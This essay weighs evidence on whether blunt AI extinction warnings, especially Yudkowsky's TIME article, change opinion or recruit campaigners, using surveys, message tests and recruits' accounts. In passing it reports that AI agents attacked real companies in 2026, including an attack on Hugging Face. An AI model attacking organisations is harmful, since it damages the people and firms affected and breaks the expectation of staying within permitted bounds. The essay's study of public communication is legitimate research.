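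Finally, Yudkowsky's result doesn't separate the effect of his bluntness from that of TIME's standing, because no participants read his argument in an outlet they distrusted, or a hedged version of it in TIME. The Observatory's first round, in December 2022, included a Washington Post article whose headline gave human extinction as the worst case for AI. It raised awareness far less than one would expect from readers' trust in the newspaper. One article is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that a stark headline in a respected publication is enough.

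### What participants wrote before they read anything

Participants gave their first answers before reading or watching anything, so those answers avoid most of these problems. The share of American participants who named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. That is growth of 78 percent. The Observatory mistakenly reports 178 percent, which is the later share as a percentage of the earlier one. With about 300 people in each round, the 5.4-point rise has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so it is probably real but could be very small.

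Anything that happened between December and April could have contributed, including Yudkowsky's interviews. The Observatory credited the surge in coverage of ChatGPT, and at least 80 percent of participants in every April survey had heard of ChatGPT. The Observatory did not test this explanation, but its judgement carries some weight because it exists to publicise extinction risk and so had good reason to credit the warnings instead.

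The Existential Risk Observatory has repeated the question since. The share was 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025, and *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports 34 percent in the latest round. The latest increase followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents attacked real companies, and the Observatory suggests that those incidents and faster technical progress caused it. The share rose by 5 points in the four months that included the blunt warnings, by only 3 in the year after April 2023, and by 10 in the latest period, which lasted less than a year and included the incidents.

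In the previous update, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Barten called the measure rough because some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. The measure counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Prolific's volunteers are not a random sample of Americans, so the titles of both updates are too broad. The trend is more reliable than any of the percentages because the method stayed much the same.

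### Message tests from 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched both sets of answers for 89 of roughly 180 people. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

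People fairly new to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, the mean estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This would support defenders of blunt warnings, who want to reach newcomers, but the test had the same weaknesses as the Observatory's, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed it. He also spoke for only about 13 minutes of the hour, during which the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, put counterarguments to him.

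The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI's progress since then may explain some of the gap, but a lecture with such a title probably also attracts people who are already worried, which limits how many minds it can change.

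Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a much less encouraging result. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a selection from 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages picked at random. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk had the lowest average score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

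Trippenbach and colleagues think that people shut out reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect an AI takeover with anything in their lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their method also measures only how strong each message is relative to the others, so some theme has to come last even if every message moves people.

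The main problem for the attention defense is that the researchers compared messages about existential risk with messages about unemployment, not with milder or harsher messages about extinction. They do suggest that most people would dismiss the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" after its boldness had caught their attention. A defender could accept all of this, because the defense is that bluntness catches attention.

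In the latest tests, in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one narrative that worked with every group. It began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe, including extinction. Yudkowsky could not have used this narrative in March 2023, because the attack had not yet happened.

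None of these tests compared a blunt warning with a hedged version of the same warning. In a simple experiment, researchers would randomly assign readers to one of two versions of an article, identical except for the stated likelihood of extinction, or to an article about something else. They would need about 390 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 48 and 58 percent in awareness, and about 2,400 per version to detect the difference between Yudkowsky's 48 percent and The Economist's 52.

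### Extinction headlines and present harms

The best-designed experiments on extinction warnings tested the critics' objection that such talk distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of them between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another saw five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

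People who read the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become less worried about present harms. They rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm slightly higher than the control group did, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 difference could be chance after accounting for the number of tests.

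One result suggested that existential warnings distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and not significant. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement about immediate harms, while participants in the second rated only one. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

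This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias or jobs. Hoes put the conclusion cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments did not measure competition for newspaper space, research budgets or legislators' time, which are more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

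The experiments also measured little about bluntness. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed most of the difference in style between Yudkowsky and other writers.

Their control group allows a rough check on the Observatory's figures. A quarter of a point on a five-point scale is about 6 percent of its range, while the 1.3-point rise in concern among Yudkowsky's readers was 13 percent of the range of the Observatory's scale. The questions differed, and a full article should have more effect than five headlines, but some of the gap may be due to the demand effect, which the Observatory could not subtract.

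### Radical tactics and radical aims

Yudkowsky might also have helped people who gave more moderate warnings of extinction by making them look reasonable, even if he persuaded no one himself. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this radical flank effect in two experiments with 2,772 Americans, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

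Participants read about one activist group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers independently varied the first group's aims and tactics. Its aims were either moderate or radical, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins or actions such as damaging companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

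Radical tactics by one group increased support for the more moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderates was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among participants who read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who read about peaceful ones. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast with the radical group and identified with them more.

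Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but they lowered support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

Yudkowsky's aims were extremely radical, but he pursued them by writing for magazines and appearing on podcasts. The groups most like him in the experiments were those with radical aims and peaceful tactics. After reading about such a group, participants supported the moderates slightly more than after reading about a group that was moderate in both aims and tactics, by 0.22 points out of 7 in one experiment and 1.75 out of 100 in the other. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Yudkowsky's kind of radicalism therefore did little for moderates in these experiments, which weakens the case that a radical flank effect explains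 the success of the extinction statement.

They might answer that the airstrike passage made him seem violent. The radical tactics described in the animal rights experiment did include advocating violence, and some readers thought his article did the same. But he was proposing a policy for governments and hadn't damaged anyone's property. Readers who saw the article as a call to violence may have reacted as participants did to stone-throwers, while others would have seen only a radical aim.

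Later experiments also make the effect look less dependable. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about a campaign for sustainable food at a British university and an American campaign against fracking. The radicals increased support for the moderates in the food campaign, but in the fracking campaign they only lost support for themselves. In six earlier experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Willer and Feinberg had found that extreme protest makes people identify less with the cause.

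Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favored a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast. If more time passed in between, or if opponents insisted that the groups were the same, the radicals' bad reputation might spread to the moderates. In 2023, two months passed between the TIME article and the extinction statement, and the White House press secretary answered a question about Yudkowsky by talking about the pause letter.

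### Whether anyone would have read it

The participants in nearly all these experiments encountered a warning because a researcher put it in front of them. Outside an experiment, most people never open an article or finish a podcast. A message's total effect on opinion is roughly

number of people reached × average effect on each

and the experiments estimate only the second factor. Suppose a hedged article raises each reader's estimate by 8 points and a blunt one by only 4, but the blunt one gets ten times as many readers. The blunt article then has five times the total effect, although it would lose in any of these tests. The attention defense is mainly a claim about the first factor, so a poor result for blunt wording among paid readers would not refute it and a good one would not confirm it.

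Bluntness is one way to get noticed, but money and well-known allies also work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on one campaign group's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with someone who already had an audience got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Trippenbach and colleagues collected Google data showing that searches about "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. The search phrase favors the statement, which contained the word "extinction", but the peak does show that a hedged warning could make people look the subject up.

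A magazine could measure the first factor directly by showing some visitors a blunt headline and others a hedged one for the same article, then counting how many in each group open it. Testing the claim about permission to speak would require asking whether people who had read a warning became more willing to bring up extinction with a friend or colleague, which none of these researchers report doing.

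## What recruits say brought them in

After encountering a warning, some people left jobs, founded groups or began to campaign. These are much bigger changes than a different answer on a questionnaire, and a defender of blunt messaging can cite them as proof that it works. Recruits can also say which article or interview moved them, which search data can't show. But a recruit may have first heard that AI might kill everyone years before deciding to do something about it.

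### Campaigners and their reasons

The clearest case of someone brought in by the TIME article is John Sherman, a Peabody-winning former television reporter who now runs a company called Storyfarm. Brockel Press' *John Sherman Literally Everyone on Earth Will Die Thats What He Wrote* (2023) quotes him as an optimist and lover of technology who came across Yudkowsky's article in March 2023, just after GPT-4's release. He said it changed his outlook on the future more than he had thought anything could. By November he had started For Humanity, a podcast solely about human extinction from AI, which was still running in May 2026 with 123 episodes.

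But Sherman recruited people differently from Yudkowsky. When describing the podcast in 2023, he said the makers of AI openly admit their work could kill all humans within two to ten years, an argument that depends on the makers' standing. A later episode covered how to discuss the risk without scaring people away. The guest, Philip Trippenbach, had tested six message themes, and extinction came last.

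Sherman is a campaigner. It is harder to find researchers or large donors who say they got involved because of one of Yudkowsky's 2023 appearances. This may matter less to Yudkowsky than it would to others. TIME reported that he had turned to public warnings because he did not think anyone would manage to make AI safe, so he wanted people to stop building it. A new campaigner for a halt would serve that goal more than a new safety researcher would.

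PauseAI, the best-known campaign for a halt, has a different origin. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), he said he had by then been thinking about AI safety for about seven years, as an abstract and very interesting topic that would never affect his family. Then GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, and he began to feel it could happen in his lifetime. Around GPT-4's launch he cried every few days for perhaps two months, which he compared to grief after the diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

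Yudkowsky's 2023 interviews cannot have introduced Meindertsma to the idea, and he says the technology made him decide to act. PauseAI took its name from the hedged pause letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), but the group's demand is closer to Yudkowsky's. It wants the largest training runs to stop for as long as it takes to make AI provably safe, rather than for the six months the letter proposed. Meindertsma conceded that he did not know how to build such an AI or even exactly how to define it.

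Meindertsma has also borrowed some of Yudkowsky's arguments. In *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2025 interview in Corporate Crime Reporter, he credits Yudkowsky with comparing humans to ants, which die because someone builds a road over their hill, not because anyone hates them. The interview took place two years after he founded the group. It shows that Yudkowsky gave him a good way to explain the danger, but not that Yudkowsky gave him a reason to quit his job.

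William Baird took both steps quickly. He left his job managing a farm in New Zealand, moved to Britain, met members of Parliament and helped organise protests, including one outside the Bletchley Park summit. The Human Podcast's *Why I Dropped Everything To Try Pause AI Development* introduces him as the UK director of PauseAI and says he had learned about AI safety only the year before. His story is good evidence that a newcomer can give up a livelihood within months. But we can't infer from his speed alone which warning moved him, because newcomers encountered the pause letter, Hinton, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky in the same period.

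The writer Robin Sloan, a later recruit, joined a San Francisco march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's because its demand was modest. The organisers wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. In *Stop AI march*, Sloan says he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, and that he admired an objective companies could conceivably meet. Yudkowsky's demand in TIME was just as definite, but he did not expect any government to meet it. Sloan already believed the world would benefit from a pause, so the wording of the demand affected only his decision to march.

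The hosts of the Bankless podcast, on the other hand, were shaken but took no obvious next step. Ryan Sean Adams said soon after recording the episode with Yudkowsky that he was still "dealing with it right now" and would need some counselling from his co-host. That co-host, David Hoffman, had heard the same interview and said he tended to shrug at this sort of thing and go about his life. In the follow-up session, a participant called 0xLucas mentioned his own "mini existential crisis", according to a reader's corrections to the *Transcript*. Distress of this kind is evidence that people understood the message, but the only sign that the hosts acted on it is the second episode they gave Yudkowsky, which brought him more listeners.

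### Newcomers on LessWrong

LessWrong offers some evidence about larger numbers of people. In 2021, no main subject category made up more than 30 percent of the site's posts. From April 2022, posts about AI rose steeply while most other categories stayed level. A member of LessWrong's team thought that two of Yudkowsky's bleak essays, the first being "Death with Dignity", had made many readers feel that the danger was real.

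This is some of the better evidence that bluntness helped cause the second step, because most of those readers had known the argument for years and only then started to write about it. But the same person noted that Google's PaLM model, which impressed Hinton, and the image generator DALL-E 2 had come out at about the same time. Training programmes for safety researchers had also begun to produce graduates. A reader who started posting about AI that spring could have been responding to any of these.

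The next wave of newcomers came from outside the community. In April 2023, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* reported many new accounts on LessWrong and said traffic had doubled in a year. One moderator mentioned a recent link from "the Times", which could mean either the newspaper or Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Even if the moderator meant his article, visiting a forum is barely a first step toward being recruited. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that year, which may have contributed to the increase in traffic.

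The moderators also did not regard every arrival as a gain. They decided to hold new users' comments until someone approved them, and they set a higher standard for posts about AI because there were so many. One moderator wrote that original AI safety research takes a fairly rare combination of intelligence and dedication, and wondered whether to encourage newcomers who misunderstood the problem or tell them that not everyone is suited to it. People can write to a politician or join a march without being researchers, so the same influx might have been more useful to PauseAI than to LessWrong.

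### What surveys asked

A survey can reach recruits who never tell their story on a podcast. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* gives the results of one that AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into the field, ran in early 2021, two years before the blunt warnings reached a mass audience. The organisation asked what people needed, but not what had brought them in. Eighty-nine people in industry and 31 academics answered the question about what would help, but only 38 and 27 respectively answered the one about missing information.

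The organiser said in a comment that she had spread the survey as widely as possible and that most respondents were new to her organisation. From the times at which responses arrived, she guessed that half of them came from the audience of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. Someone who found the survey through Miles might have first heard of the problem from a friend or a book. But if her guess is even roughly right, explanatory videos were reaching a good share of the interested public before Yudkowsky went on Bankless.

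The surveys have different samples, and only some of their questions concern either step.

| Source | Who answered | What it says about recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support, early 2021 | Up to 120 people on a single question; survey shared widely | Perhaps half came through Rob Miles |
| Vael Gates's interviews | Close to 100 AI researchers | Only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment |
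| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course | 61 people; survey announced on LessWrong | The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship; 2 planned to seek funding |

Gates's figure shows that many researchers had not taken even the first step. A warning that reached beyond the usual forums could have been useful to them, whatever its tone. But Gates's interviews and the doctoral student Marius Hobbhahn's conversations with more than 100 academics both led to advice to explain rather than try to convince, to take criticism seriously and to share published papers. Neither compared this approach with a blunt one, so the advice is based on how the conversations felt to the people having them.

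The course's respondents, by contrast, had done much more than hear about AI risk. They had signed up for a course in AI safety and then filled in a survey about it, so they were bound to look unusually ready for a career in the field. Their career plans also don't show who first alarmed them.

The community surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers have a related problem, because they ask members how they found the community. Someone who joined in 2015 and began to campaign about AI after the TIME article would correctly name a friend or a blog from 2015. Someone who read the article and went straight to PauseAI might never see the survey. The surveys can therefore miss Yudkowsky's effect on both old members and new recruits.

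Applications to courses and fellowships between 2022 and 2024 come closer to measuring decisions, because applying takes effort. But a rise in the total would be weak evidence that the warnings caused it. Organisers also added and advertised programmes, and ChatGPT made AI an attractive career for people who had never worried about extinction. It would be more useful to know what share of new applicants first heard of the risk in the spring of 2023, and what share had known of it for years but applied only then. Organisers could distinguish these groups by asking on the application form when people first heard of the risk and why they were applying now.

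### How far to trust an origin story

People also remember some causes better than others. A reader can recall where she was when she read "Literally everyone on Earth will die," but she has no such moment to recall from three months of finding a chatbot steadily more impressive, even if those months did more to change her mind. Sherman mentioned GPT-4 only as something that had just come out, but it may be why he found an alarming article about future machines believable.

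Accounts of one person's path can vary within a year. In *Safety First*, a WIRED story on PauseAI, Meaker (2023) writes that Meindertsma had been interested in AI for a couple of years before ChatGPT's release made him worry. In the interview published the following April, the figure was about seven years, and he talked about GPT-3 and GPT-4. The two versions are compatible, since an interest in AI is not quite the same as an interest in AI safety, and in both the technology came first. But anyone coding such stories for a survey could easily misdate his first step by five years.

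It is also unclear who counts as a recruit. When Meindertsma gave the interview, about 800 people had joined PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat service, and the largest protest had drawn maybe 20. The gap is large even though the members lived in several countries and most could not have come to any one protest. In 2026, a suspect in an attack on Sam Altman was found to have been active on the server. Fortune reported that PauseAI condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. If being active on the server did not make him a member, PauseAI should not count everyone else on it as a recruit.

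### People whom the warnings frightened or repelled

Podcasts about AI risk interview people who joined, so they leave out anyone who read half of an article, found it absurd or unbearable, and never thought about the subject again. Some people who were put off do comment on LessWrong, where readers care enough about the site to complain.

One of them, who lived in a rural area and had no technical training, wrote in 2022 that talk about AI caused them severe anxiety. They had hidden the whole category, were close to blocking the site, and described each visit since "Death with Dignity" as a gamble. Another member replied kindly that anyone could probably contribute. The anxious reader answered that this seemed to mean risking a family's livelihood for work that would cause constant anxiety. In a discussion after the TIME article, another reader responded to a post that quoted an angry attack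 on Yudkowsky. This reader called the post helpful and wrote of having been "paralyzed by the fear" after reading him.

The attack came from someone who had discovered Yudkowsky's work at college and spent their twenties in the community around it. They wrote it as an imaginary argument between their own conflicting feelings about the TIME article. One voice blamed Yudkowsky for derailing the writer's life, and another thought he had made people either laugh at him or hoard computer chips. A third objected that none of this was a counterargument. The writer was already disappointed before the article appeared, so it confirmed their departure more than it caused it.

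These comments come from people who were unusually exposed to the arguments, so, like the campaigners, they are not a fair sample. A LessWrong reader in the same discussion posted remarks by a YouTube commentator on American politics that give a rough idea of how the silent majority reacts. The commentator said that about 90 percent of his viewers usually stay through the main part of a video, but that the share can drop suddenly to 70 percent or less. Whenever he checked the moment of the drop, he found that he had used an emotionally charged word. He was not talking about AI and did not run an experiment, but his figures include people who probably would not have written to tell him why they left.

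Meindertsma has met the same reaction in person. When he tells people about the danger, he says, some call it science fiction and others would rather not think about it. Many respond instinctively that extinction would not matter because everyone would be dead. He believes that people deny threats they see no way to prevent, and are more likely to accept bad news if they are also told what they can do about it.

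His theory might explain why fear led some people to campaign and paralysed others. Adams came away from the Bankless interview with the message that nobody could do much. The TIME article, which Sherman credits, was as frightening but contained a demand that readers could support. Two people are far too few to establish the pattern, and PauseAI has an obvious interest in believing that people need something to join.

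### The same hundred recruits

An invented example shows how little a count of recruits can settle. Suppose 100 campaigners say truthfully that a blunt warning prompted them to join. Let *a* be the share of them who would have joined within the year anyway, because of ChatGPT or a hedged warning. Let *d* be the number of other people who would have joined but whom the warning put off. The net gain by the end of the year is

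100 × (1 − *a*) − *d*

| Invented case | Would have joined anyway | Put off | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Small effect | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Harmful effect | 80 | 40 | −20 |

An interviewer would hear the same 100 sincere stories in all three cases. More stories would not help, because *a* depends on what the recruits would have done if 2023 had gone differently, and *d* depends on people the interviewer never meets.

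The net gain ignores when people joined, so it can understate the warning's effect. If 80 people would have joined anyway but the warning brought them in three months sooner, it added 20 years of work in total. Those early months matter a lot to people who think AI might kill everyone within a decade. The net gain also counts everyone equally, although one founder may achieve more than the other 99 put together.

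Sherman is hard to place in the table. He had worked in television news, and news outlets widely covered the extinction statement two months after he read Yudkowsky's article, so he would very probably have heard of the risk by June even without the article. It is much less certain that the statement's single hedged sentence would have led him to make 123 episodes about the risk.
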